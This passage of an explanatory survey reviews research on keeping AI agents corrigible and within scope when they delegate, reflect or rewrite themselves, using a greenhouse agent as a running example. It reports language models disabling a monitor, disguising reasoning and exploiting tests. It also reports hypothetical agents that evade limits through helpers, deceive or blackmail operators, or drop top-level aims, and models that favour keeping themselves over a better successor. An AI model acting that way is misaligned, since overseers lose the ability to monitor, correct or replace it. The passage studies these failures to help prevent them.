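Designers could use the same method for a scope limit by listing the actions that create unscoped helpers and penalising them. Since yields run from 0 to 1, a penalty of 1.01 would be enough, and the unlimited helper would be worth 0.95 − 1.01 = −0.06. Corrigibility alone would not enforce the limit, because a helper might accept every correction and still drain the neighbours' tank until somebody noticed.

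Hudson tested the basic construction in three experiments, but the agent could not build another agent in any of them. In the first, an agent on a grid was supposed to accept an authorised shutdown signal and disable an unauthorised one. It usually did so with the transformed goal and almost never with four alternatives, including extra rewards for accepting changes. In the second, an agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision changed its goal. The transformed goal brought the agent closest to the intended behaviour. Large rewards for accepting changes did about as well overall, but they often led the agent to ignore ripe fruit beside it and go after supervised fruit to have its goal changed.

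The third experiment used three language models and programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found they meant to cheat. When their instructions were to pass the tests and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs. When their instructions described the transformed goal instead, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still exploited the tests in 92% of runs. This is by design, because the method makes a system accept correction without improving its original goal. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the models had been trained on the goal, because they were following a written description of it.

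### Five objectives in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an assistant five separate objectives and weights them so that the safety objectives always outweigh the task. The assistant can ask for approval and wait, act without asking, or switch itself off. The weights below are one set that meets the conditions for a single round, if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact the assistant can register is 0.1.

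| Objective | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for human approval | −1 to 1 | 34 |
| Keep the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 30 |
| Tell the truth | −1 or 1 | 22 |
| Have little impact | −1 to 0 | 21 |
| Do the task well | −1 to 1 | 1 |

The assistant can gain at most 2 on its task, by going from the worst result to the best. The smallest impact loses it 0.1 × 21 = 2.1, so no success at the task can justify any impact. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy for such an assistant is to ask and wait, tell the truth, leave the switch alone, keep its impact to a minimum, and only then do the task as well as it can.

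The version with several rounds includes an action called "spawn", which starts a new agent. Nayebi requires every new agent to be corrigible and to pass the requirement on, and ensures this by defining "spawn" so that the new agent receives the same five objectives. The theorem therefore assumes inheritance and does not show that the assistant would choose it. It gives this limit on the chance that the assistant fails at some point in T rounds:

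P(failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

ε combines the errors in the learned objectives with the errors in planning, and C is larger when the safety margins between the weights are narrower. If there are no errors, the chance of failure is zero. Failure means that the assistant acts or switches itself off without approval, lies, or has an impact it should have avoided. What its helpers do is not part of the calculation. If the assistant had 20 helpers and each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed could be as high as 20%.

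Even for a single agent, the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. The proof requires safety margins wider than anything the assistant could gain in later rounds, so the assistant must discount those rounds steeply. Nayebi states that γ must be below 1/3 at best, unless designers also cap the rewards. The order of the weights makes the condition stricter, because the margin for low impact can't exceed the weight of that objective, while the possible reward in a later round includes four safety weights at least that large. γ therefore has to be below 1/9. At γ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is 111 after three rounds and about 1.1 billion after ten. If capping the rewards made γ = 0.9 possible, the sum would be about 1,700 after 50 rounds. Tětek and colleagues found the same kind of growth for agents that make small mistakes and can rewrite themselves.

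The low-impact objective is a form of AUP, the measure that Armstrong's subagent got around. The objective compares what the assistant believes about the world just before and just after a step, so it may miss a helper that stands still for its first turn. The approval rule is probably the strongest protection against such a helper. It requires a person to agree before the assistant starts any new agent, but the protection depends on that person understanding what the new agent will do.

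Nayebi also considers helpers that somebody has altered after their creation, and proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. This is because someone could build an agent that misbehaves only if another program finishes running, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish. Inspectors can check behaviour over a fixed number of steps by running the agent many times. But the test in Nayebi's proof passes any agent whose estimated rate of misbehaviour is below a quarter, so it would probably pass a successor that left the greenhouse in one run out of ten.

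### Preferences about how a result comes about

Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, suspects that researchers have had trouble with corrigibility because they usually picture an agent that cares only about how the world ends up. In his sketch, a paperclip-making AI rates each plan by how well it fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the ratings and picks a plan that does well on both.

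The second concept covers everything that happens during the plan. An AI that cared only about people being in control at the end could take control from them now and return it much later. By contrast, a greenhouse agent that wanted its work to stay inside the greenhouse throughout would reject a plan to drain the neighbours' tank on Monday and refill it by Sunday.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to successors. An AI that deliberately built an incorrigible successor would do so as part of a plan, and that plan would rate very badly for human control. Suppose the greenhouse agent's plan with an unlimited helper rates 0.95 for yield and 0.10 for staying inside, while its plan with a limited helper rates 0.90 and 0.95. With equal weights, the averages are 0.525 and 0.925, so the agent builds the limited helper. It doesn't need a formal definition of a subagent if its concept of staying inside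 is close enough to a person's to rule out timers and contractors as well.

Byrnes acknowledges that the AI might still build an incorrigible successor by accident. He leaves open how the AI would learn the concepts and what would happen in situations where they no longer made sense. It might notice that the things it usually associates with a concept no longer occurred together, and then rate the plan lower or ask a person. An agent that compares thousands of plans will also tend to pick ones that score too high on its concept of staying inside the limit, and such errors are likely when a plan involves an unusual kind of helper.

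One reader pointed out, and Byrnes agreed, that the earlier research had not been restricted to future states. The utility function of Soares and colleagues, for example, depends on everything the agent does and observes in all three steps. That agent still left the stop command out of its machines, so preferences have to cover the whole course of a plan and also make the agent worse off when its helper misbehaves. Another reader thought the proposal far too abstract and asked for a toy world in which "the human remains in control" was an explicit formula. Without one, it is hard to know whether the concept would cover a helper that its designers had not imagined.

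### Goals shaped like subgoals

Wentworth and Lorell, who had argued that agents tend to close the gaps in their preferences, proposed in 2025 to get considerate behaviour from the structure of the goal. They contrast two people baking a cake. One cares about nothing else and doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. The other is a chef who bakes the cake to help a restaurant succeed, and so has to leave eggs for the next order, put things where the other chefs will find them, and keep the counters clear. A subgoal has many such unwritten limits, because it is only useful if it doesn't spoil the rest of the work.

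They suggest building an AI whose goals are all of this second kind, with no final goal above them. Many different projects need the same few things, such as clean plates, counter space and money. An AI that kept these available would mostly stay out of the way of whatever other people were doing. If it treated delegated work the same way, its helpers would have the same restraint.

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, agreed that an agent that delegates has a reason to make its helpers correctable, because it needs to be able to stop and redirect them. But the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and Harms saw no reason for the AI to respect anyone who wanted something else. Wentworth and Lorell had acknowledged that a chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Harms predicted that an AI with only subgoals would turn the universe into batteries,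 computers and robots, since these are useful for almost any project.

Wentworth replied that the AI would do so only where this didn't interfere with other subgoals, and that it would leave the batteries and robots for others to use. Harms found the explanation helpful but doubted that fixed limits would work in practice. In his experience, they are either easy to get around or so strict that the AI can hardly act. He preferred an AI that stops and asks a particular person when a plan looks unusually hard to reverse, but Wentworth and Lorell's AI may not have such a person to ask. Another reader noted that good plans sometimes interfere with other people's work for a while, as when a restaurant closes for renovation and its chefs lose their wages.

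Another suggestion was to replace fixed limits with prices. The AI would simulate a market in which each part of its work pays for the resources it uses and the noise, heat and pollution it produces. In the greenhouse example, the neighbours' water is worth 0.05 to the tomatoes and 0.30 to the beans, so the agent would leave the water alone at any price in between. But the agent has to include the beans when it sets the price. If it counts only its own other projects, and the most any of them could gain from the water is 0.01, it will take the water for the greenhouse.

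## Can the agent be built so that it does not plan through other agents?

An agent with a carefully written goal still compares all the helpers it could build, and its designers rely on the harmful ones getting low scores. The designers could instead change how the agent plans, so that it calculates no advantage from having a helper, or arrange its surroundings so that a helper always comes too late to be useful.

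### Cutting the links to other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, by Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger (2021), describes "lonely causal decision theory", under which an agent plans as if its choices could not affect what any other agent decides. Shimi and Hubinger wanted to rule out deception, which is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Planning this way also removes the usual reason to build a subagent.

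The agent starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what and labels show which points are decisions by agents. It then takes three steps:

1. It follows every path from its present choice to another agent's decision, including its own later decisions, and cuts the last link in each.
2. It gives each disconnected decision fixed probabilities, based on a prior guess about what it will itself choose.
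3. It picks the action with the best expected consequences in the cut diagram, as causal decision theory would.

For the greenhouse agent, a small diagram has two paths:

- choice → yield
- choice → helper's program → helper's decision → yield

Suppose working alone gives a yield of 0.80. Building a helper takes time, so the agent's own work would yield only 0.75, but a helper that decides to take the neighbours' water adds 0.20. The agent ignores any effect the program has on the helper's decision. If its prior probability of building the helper is 10%, it assumes a 10% chance that a helper will take the water, whatever it does now.

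| Choice | Expected yield, full diagram | Expected yield, cut diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.82 |
| Builds the unlimited helper | 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95 | 0.75 + 0.02 = 0.77 |

The agent works alone. It knows that writing the program would put a program on the disk, but it doesn't expect this to change how any helper acts. The prior guess adds the same 0.02 to both rows, so a different guess would lead to the same choice. A helper that kept to the greenhouse would look just as useless, so the agent also gives up delegation its designers would have welcomed. Shimi and Hubinger concede that such an agent can't ask a person to open a door.

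The agent's prior guess about a later decision matters when the agent can prepare for that decision but can't influence it. Suppose digging a tank today lowers the yield by 0.02 regardless of what happens next, but also raises it by 0.10 if tomorrow's agent fills the tank. Today's agent treats tomorrow's decision as unaffected by its own actions, but it digs if it already thinks the tank has more than a 20% chance of being filled. It would also lay a pipe for an unlimited helper that it expected somebody else to build. One reader therefore thought "myopic" was a misleading word for an agent that can plan years ahead, and the reply suggested "agent myopia" instead.

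### Indifference to its own future

An LCDT agent treats its later self as another agent it can't influence. It therefore sees no benefit in rewriting itself, and Shimi and Hubinger expect it to do nothing, since that takes the least effort. This protection is fragile. When they tried a version that cuts links only after the path has passed through one other decision, it rewrote itself in all but one of the test problems that allowed it.

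Hubinger argued in the comments that an agent that starts with LCDT has no reason to stop using it. But the agent has no reason to keep LCDT either. Joe Collman, another commenter, gave the example of an agent that deletes itself to free disk space because it assumes its future self will produce the same output anyway. The greenhouse agent might delete the code that cuts the links if the spare memory were worth 0.001 of today's yield. The next day it would be an ordinary planner and build the unlimited helper. LCDT is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

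Hubinger replied to Collman that the agent would make the same mistake in training, where its developers could see and correct it. An LCDT agent has no reason to behave well in training in order to misbehave later. This advantage helps only if training gives the agent the same opportunity to delete the code and the developers can undo the result.

Collman raised a similar difficulty about new agents. An LCDT agent won't aim to create one, but it may create one by accident. Suppose the greenhouse agent writes a better forecasting program, and the version that forecasts best happens to contain a planner that rents machines elsewhere. The agent counts the forecasts because they raise the yield directly, but it gives no weight to what the planner decides. It therefore has no reason to prefer a version without the planner.

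For the same reason, designers can't simply add LCDT to a penalty for harm. At λ = 1, the penalty in the previous section made the unlimited helper worth only 0.65. In the cut diagram, the agent expects the same harm from the helper's decision whether or not it builds the helper, so the penalty no longer counts against building it. A small side benefit, such as a tidier workbench, could lead the agent to build the helper.

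### Which parts of the diagram are agents?

LCDT works only if the diagram labels the right things as agents. A timer that opens the neighbours' valve at two every night would probably be labelled as machinery, so the agent would leave the timer's links intact, count the extra water and build it. Shimi and Hubinger warn that none of the guarantees hold if the agent models a person as a mechanism in which no single part is labelled an agent. One reader imagined such an agent believing that it could never influence a person, while still finding inputs to a biological neural network that produced useful results.

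Designers therefore again have to define a subagent, which Armstrong thought almost impossible. Shimi and Hubinger suggest that large language models may already have a concept of agency, since so much human writing relies on one. Designers could also teach the system to classify things as agents the way people do, which would err on the side of caution because people readily treat things as agents. But too much caution would make the system useless. If the greenhouse agent classified the pump controller as an agent, it would have no reason to switch on the pump.

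Even with correct labels, the agent can exploit others' decisions without changing them. In Collman's example, one agent expects another to press a certain button and rewires the buttons to change what they do. Similarly, the greenhouse agent could run the neighbour's garden hose into its own tank, and she would still turn it on every morning. The reply to Collman was that the agent has no reason to hide what it has done, but the neighbour would still lose her water until she discovered the change.

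Cutting links in the agent's causal diagram can also leave it with contradictory beliefs. In Collman's example, an LCDT agent burns a kite while somebody is flying it, and may then be 99% sure that the kite is gone but 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Hubinger accepted this because the contradiction arises only when the agent makes a decision, while the agent learns from a model with the links intact. Collman still worried that the agent's choices would depend on how somebody had happened to draw the diagram.

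### An agent that counts only the present episode

A simpler way to keep an agent from putting effort into helpers is to make it ignore everything after the current episode. *Partial Agency* treats this as one of several ways an agent can leave routes of influence unused. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Hubinger, calls it time-limited myopia and collects cases where it fails.

One test gives the agent a button that yields +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only this episode should press it. But if the agent thinks its predecessor faced the same button and reasoned the same way, its own choice is evidence about whether it is about to lose 10. If q is the probability that the predecessor made the same choice, the agent expects 1 − 10q if it presses and −10(1 − q) if it doesn't.

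| Probability that the predecessor chose the same | Presses | Doesn't press | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4 | −5 | presses |
| 55% | −4.5 | −4.5 | either |
| 75% | −6.5 | −2.5 | doesn't press |
| 100% | −9 | 0 | doesn't press |

When q is above 55%, the agent gives up a point now for the sake of the next episode, even though it places no value on that episode. This way of reasoning is called superrationality. An agent using causal decision theory would press at any value of q, because nothing it does now can change its predecessor's choice.

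The same calculation applies to building a helper. Suppose the greenhouse agent counts only today's crates, and it can give up 1 crate today to build a helper that brings in 10 tomorrow. If it is sure enough that yesterday's agent reasoned the same way, it builds the helper. Its goal still covers only today, but it acts as if the goal covered the whole season.

Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. In another version of the test, the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability p to already being past that step expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it refrains if p is above 10%. An agent might also give up a point for its predecessor if it suspects that it is a simulation the predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist. A short time horizon doesn't guarantee a suitable goal either, because an agent could care only about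 the present episode and still want the button left unpressed.

Xu and Hubinger conclude that designers may need a "dumb decision theory", which would ignore such reasoning and never lead an agent to become or create an agent without the same blind spots. Causal decision theory has most of the traits they want, but agents that use it have a reason to rewrite themselves. An agent that cared only about the current episode would have this reason only if rewriting itself brought a benefit before the episode ended.

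One reader of the essay later argued that current training methods already push reward-seeking agents towards most of these traits, because those methods reward each action separately. The same reader doubted that anyone could guarantee the condition about self-modification, since long-term values seemed likely to prevail once an agent had reasoned for long enough. Another reader thought that giving an AI such precise blind spots would be about as hard as aligning it.

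LCDT handles the basic button because the agent assumes that its choices in different episodes are independent. It may not handle uncertainty about where the agent is. One commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* described an outsider that runs 1,000 simulated copies of the agent and rewards a particular action. The agent might then choose that action because it is probably one of the copies. LCDT might not remove this incentive, since a simple program that checks the action and gives the reward would hardly count as an agent.

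### Long-range work by imitation

An agent that can't plan through people or its later selves seems unable to do much. Hubinger answers that it can imitate something that plans well. His usual example is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves, each of which can consult further copies. The imitator aims only to produce the output HCH would produce.

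Suppose somebody asks for a ten-year plan for the greenhouse, and the agent imitates a careful team of growers. It predicts a 70% chance that they would recommend a new boiler, 25% better glass, and 5% an unlimited helper. It recommends the boiler because that is the most likely match. The unlimited helper would grow more tomatoes, but the agent isn't scored on tomatoes. The agent may have to think about the next ten years to predict what the growers would recommend, but its score doesn't depend on how those years turn out.

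An ordinary causal planner could cheat at this task. If it can alter its internal model of the growers, it may make them recommend the same thing every time, which is easier to match. Shimi and Hubinger designed a test problem around this possibility. Their LCDT agent doesn't cheat because it assumes its actions won't change the growers' decision.

Critics reply that the long-range planning still happens, but inside the imitation. A ten-year plan works because the planner has traced the consequences of each step, so an accurate imitation has to trace them too, and it will reproduce any scheming in the original. A less accurate imitation may lose the foresight that made the plan useful. Collman thought that most problems, deception in particular, "get moved to the simulation rather than solved".

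Hubinger accepted that imitating a deceptive process would produce deception, but claimed that a myopic imitator of a safe process would add no aims of its own. Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would be free of deception. Small errors could also matter because HCH consults itself so often. If each consultation had an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, there would be a 63% chance of at least one in 100 consultations. Collman thought this would be manageable if the model of the humans accurately estimated its own uncertainty and passed that estimate on.

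He argued more forcefully about the subagents inside the imitation. A faithful simulation of a team of growers contains parts that behave like growers. An LCDT agent assumes it can't influence agents, so it would misjudge any change to its simulation that worked through those parts. Hubinger called this a real concern. The agent would have to predict the growers without running anything that counts as an agent, which might be safer but might also be impossible to do efficiently.

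Moving the planning to growers is worthwhile if people can examine how growers plan before a machine copies it, since people understand growers' thinking far better than a new AI's. Any limit on delegation then depends on how the growers delegate. If they routinely hire contractors without telling them that the work is limited to the greenhouse, the imitator will plan to do the same.

### A sealed room

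Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a short horizon with a physical barrier. Their agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the button that opens the room's only door is pressed, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit. A new episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

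BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward in the present episode. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all its rewards for that episode, so power outside the room is useless to it. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 from each, or 8 in total. If it persuaded the operator to leave after six steps and start a helper, the episode would end and it would get only 4.8. Armstrong's oracle could arrange for somebody to build an unsealed copy of it, but a copy of BoMAI that starts work after the last reward can't increase BoMAI's reward.

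One kind of outside helper might still be useful to BoMAI. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and BoMAI could suspect that the stored number is what counts. It might then trick the operator into starting a process that later changes that number. If nobody had ever altered the memory before, no past experience would contradict this suspicion.

Cohen and colleagues respond by making BoMAI prefer models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model with ℓ cells of working memory gets a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that freezes the outside world until the episode is over can use less memory than one that tracks how today's words lead to tampering next week. If the second model needs five more cells, its weight is 32 times smaller at β = 0.5 and 100,000 times smaller at β = 0.1.

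"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves two main results about BoMAI's long-run behavior. The first is that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less and less often over time. The second, a safety theorem, is that the probability that BoMAI settles permanently on "benign" models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. A model is benign if the rewards of an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause.

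The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The true world and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities that BoMAI considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than a true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is shut.

The assumption about memory is the least certain. It replaced two earlier assumptions, according to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online post about the work. The evidence for it comes from ten standard test environments for learning agents. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a longer version of the paper, compares the size of each environment with the width of the smallest neural network that performed above the median. The width generally rises with size, from 20 units for an environment with 2 variables to 400 and 1,600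 for two environments with 24. The fourfold gap between the last two shows that the measure is rough. The theorem also depends on a comparison between a room and the same room plus its surroundings, which nobody had yet tested.

The proof excludes tampering, so it doesn't cover self-modification. It describes a fixed algorithm and doesn't show that BoMAI would leave that algorithm alone if it could edit it. BoMAI is also impractical, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. There is only an informal argument that BoMAI is safe before it settles on a benign model. The argument is that BoMAI should learn early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

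A helper could still appear as a side effect. BoMAI earns reward for advice the operator finds convincing, whether or not it is correct. If the operator likes a plan that includes an unlimited helper, BoMAI has a reason to recommend it and no reason to mention the neighbours' water. The operator would then build the helper after the episode. Cohen and colleagues regard deception as a fault people can fix by trial and error, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best case against the plan. The longer version suggests putting two rival agents in the same room, where both lose if the door opens early. This works only if the operator checks the advice before acting on it, because the barrier does nothing once the operator is outside.

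They consider blackmail more serious. BoMAI could demand high rewards by threatening damage outside, and it would have no reason to call off the damage afterwards. But it can only do harm through an operator who acts as "its agent", so the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing. The rule about the door also gives BoMAI an incentive to hide danger from the operator. If it worked out that the greenhouse was on fire, it would do better to keep quiet, because the operator, if warned, would run out and end the episode.

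### Planning inside an abstract domain

A chess program cannot plan to build helpers, even without containment, because it represents only a board, the legal moves and a way of scoring positions. No legal move rents a computer or hires an assistant, so the program cannot find a plan that does, however long it searches. It does plan through its opponent's decisions, which LCDT would forbid, but the opponent in its model can only move pieces.

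A chess program can be far stronger than any human player without gaining options beyond chess moves. Omohundro's chess robot, however, has a goal about games in the real world, and the chess agent of Everitt and colleagues can type commands into its own software, so neither would be limited to chess moves.

A greenhouse planner could work the same way. It would search over settings for the vents, lamps and pumps in a simulation where the water supply is a fixed number. It would never compare helpers, so nobody would have to define what counts as a helper. Its best plan would yield 0.80, and its designers would give up the 0.90 that a well-behaved helper could bring.

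The obvious objection is that no complete set of rules describes a greenhouse. As with the agent whose model stopped at the wall, better forecasts may require extending the simulation to the neighbours' pipes, which would let the planner find plans that work through the outside world. The designers could leave the pipes out and accept worse forecasts, but a general system may extend the simulation by itself. Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without ever observing it. Yudkowsky argues that general intelligence has no separate modules, which suggests that designers couldn't easily remove this knowledge.

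Chess programs show that a system can be very capable in one domain without modeling the rest of the world. A system with a broader job, which must deal with suppliers, weather and customers, needs to model them. The objection is therefore strong for a system that runs the whole business and weak for one that only sets the vents.

A general system could know about the neighbours and still leave the planning to a narrow program. Something would then have to decide what to put into the program's simulation, when to run it and whether to follow the result. If the general system makes those decisions with an ordinary planner, it can bypass the narrow program and build a helper.

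The narrow program also stays safe only while its search space contains nothing that can plan. Ten dials with 20 positions each give about 10 trillion combinations, and none of them is an agent. If the designers instead let the program write control software for the pumps, some of the candidate programs may themselves plan. A candidate that scored well in simulation could behave quite differently when connected to real pipes.

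## Do present-day AI agents keep their limits when they reflect, rewrite themselves or delegate?

The theorems concern agents with an explicitly written utility function. Most AI agents in use today are large language models, programs trained on text, that can also operate tools such as a file system or a web browser. Training gives them tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations, and nobody can inspect a model and read its goal. Experiments on them are therefore only indirect evidence about the theory.

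Safety training, written instructions and software outside the model can each limit these agents. More training may weaken a learned tendency to refuse, and a careless summary may leave out an instruction, but the outside software keeps working until somebody changes it.

### Stepping back from a task

An agent might lose a limit just by becoming better at long projects. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's plans as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its present action at the bottom. For the greenhouse agent, the stack might run from "follow the grower's instructions" through "raise the yield" and "fix the watering" to "repair pump 3". If the pump is beyond repair, the agent should step back to "fix the watering" and look for another way. It wastes effort if it waits too long to step back from a plan it will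 abandon anyway, or if it steps back so early that it keeps working out the same plan again.

Lucassen and colleagues propose a rule, counterfactual priority change, for when an agent should step back. The agent should return to an item in its stack if planning afresh from there, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. The rule also covers the items at the top. Suppose the agent would drop "follow the grower's instructions" if it examined that aim. It behaves well until it applies the rule throughout its stack, and then it examines the aim and drops it. This happens only if the agent steps back roughly as the rule prescribes and its top-level aims are ones it would change on reflection.

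Their experiments used models that are now old. In the first, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solved quadratic equations. The experimenters told them to start by factoring, which didn't work for these equations, so they had to switch to the quadratic formula. The experimenters then cut off the written reasoning every 50 characters and asked the model each time whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 recommended a change much more often just before the point where it had actually switched, as the rule predicts, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. Different wordings of the question produced quite different answers, and the experimenters had no good way to choose which wording to use.

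A second experiment tested planning more generally by having models choose among three gambling machines with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst of the four models, and none of the three versions of GPT-4 was consistently the best. No model reliably settled on the machine with the highest average payout.

The third looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 compared pairs of cards from the game Dominion, taken from sets of six. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles. When the experimenters pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it. Lucassen and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be approaching stable preferences that still allow people to correct them, or may be on the way to resisting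 correction once few inconsistencies remain.

A model that removes circular preferences may still keep an instruction to stay inside the greenhouse. Circular preferences are a clear fault because an agent that has them might pay for a series of swaps and end up where it began, and the instruction doesn't have that kind of fault. A closer test would be to give a model a limit that makes a long task harder and check whether the model reconsiders the limit when it gets stuck. None of the three experiments did this, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

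### Can a goal stay tied to one context?

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, presents both sides of the underlying disagreement. One participant, Matt, thinks a highly capable system must be able to pursue goals well but need not pursue one fixed goal everywhere. Its goal, if it has one, can depend on the context. His opponent thinks context-dependent goals are unstable under reflection.

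Their example is an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project. Matt thinks it could do this well and still see no reason to hack into a server for extra computer chips. A system can use only part of its knowledge when it plans, so the AI might understand how to seize the chips without ever drawing on that knowledge to make plans. It would have learned a set of effective habits, which need not include theft.

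The opponent replies that research constantly requires an agent to notice what it lacks, work out where to get it and revise the plan. An AI that can do this while producing original results must have learned a very general habit of doing so. He claims that any original six-month project would have more than ten parts that differ more from the AI's training than the search for chips does. If the AI can manage those, it will probably look for chips too.

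Matt could not refute this, but he doubted that the habit would reach all of the AI's knowledge. A language model that can name Tom Cruise's mother may fail to name her son when given her name. Similarly, the knowledge it can use in a plan may depend on how the problem comes up. He also imagined developers training the AI to favour one scientist's style of research. He expected this to change which ideas the AI considered without giving it a goal of working in that style.

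The opponent accepted that training could produce such a style but doubted it would last. After six months, the AI might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of idea and practise having them. The style would be more likely to last if it were part of the AI's goal. The greenhouse agent whose model of the world stops at the wall has the same weakness, because failed forecasts give it a reason to extend the model.

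One reader suggested there might be a middle range in which an AI pursues goals well enough to be useful but doesn't examine the conflicts among its instructions. He compared such an AI to an accountant who works for the Nazis for 40 years and thinks only about the accounts. Someone replied that hard problems make an agent re-evaluate its strategy now and then. The reader then proposed blocking such re-evaluation only above a certain level in the stack of plans. The reply was that this may be possible, but the block would have to hold even after six months on a nearly impossible problem, when it stood in the way of a solution.

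The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks safe AIs don't need long-term goals suited to extreme optimisation. In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he grants that an AI would produce a worthless future if it optimised extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals. In his view, safe AIs instead need to follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, and these motives can apply to actions rather than outcomes. For example, an agent with a rule against lying refuses to lie now even if it will tell five lies later as a result, because it isn't trying to minimise the total number of lies.

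An AI of this kind can still plan years ahead when its instructions ask it to. Carlsmith doubts that consistency forces a capable agent to maximise one fixed utility function, partly because the losses from inconsistency may be small compared with everything else that affects its success. He is more concerned that a strong planner will find a harmful route that its rules don't mention. He answers that developers can also restrict the AI's options, so that few such routes remain and each carries some risk of failure. He is most hopeful about this for AIs of intermediate ability. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power.

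The kind of agent Carlsmith describes would keep a scope limit when delegating if it understood that sending an unlimited helper breaks the instruction. People usually understand that being told to stay out of the neighbours' garden also rules out sending a friend in. But the agent has no special reason to protect its limit in the future, since Carlsmith wants it to obey an instruction now even if it will stop obeying afterwards. Its developers would have to check for themselves that each new version keeps the limit.

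### Agents that train or rewrite themselves

Agents can lose safe behaviour through self-improvement without choosing to. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls this misevolution. In one set of tests, every language model became less safe after training on data it had generated itself, and the losses built up with each round of training. SEAgent, an agent that trained on tasks it devised, also became less safe in most of the risk categories of RiOSWorld, a set of tests for agents that use computers.

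These models probably became less safe because their training rewarded finished tasks and did little to reinforce refusals. They did not compare two versions of themselves and choose the less safe one, as the agents in the theorems do. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't help here, because it covers only changes that an agent chooses after foreseeing their effects.

An agent can also change without retraining, for instance by storing new skills and memories for later use. *SEABench* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for agents that evolve this way over long periods. It is designed to separate failures caused by self-evolution from failures the agent would have had anyway.

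Some coding agents edit their own source code. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), for example, keeps an archive of modified versions and selects among them by benchmark score. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, points out that better scores don't by themselves show that such a system is safe, or that it has improved at anything outside the tests. This selection protects a limit only if the score reflects it. If one version of the greenhouse agent had the limit and yielded 0.90, and another lacked it and yielded 0.91, selection by yield would keep the second.

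Yang's own proposal puts the limits where the agent can't edit them. The agent may suggest changes to its skills, memory and instructions, but it has no write access to its permissions, the tests that judge new versions, the audit log or the shutdown mechanism. A new version must beat the old one by a set margin on held-out tasks and pass a safety threshold. If the rules are missing or the evaluator's result is uncertain, the system rejects the change. Yang offers this as a design and reports no working version. Like the oracle's sealed computer, it would restrain an agent whatever its dispositions, but only as long as the outside software remained secure.

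To test directly whether an agent would keep a scope limit, experimenters could let it edit the file that contains the limit, give it work that the limit makes harder, and see which versions it keeps. The self-training results don't show whether a model would choose to remove a restriction, because they measure how safely it behaves after an update.

### How models judge their own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's advice about a software upgrade depends on whether it is in the role of the deployed system facing replacement or the proposed successor. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which the new system scored better than the old one, by about 2 percentage points on average and at most 5. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same figures, once in each role.

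The experimenters defined the self-preservation rate as how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the deployed system but switching to the new one when it was the successor. A model that always or never recommended the upgrade would score zero. Of 23 models, 13 scored above 40% and five above 60%. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Grok-4-fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
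| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 3.5% |

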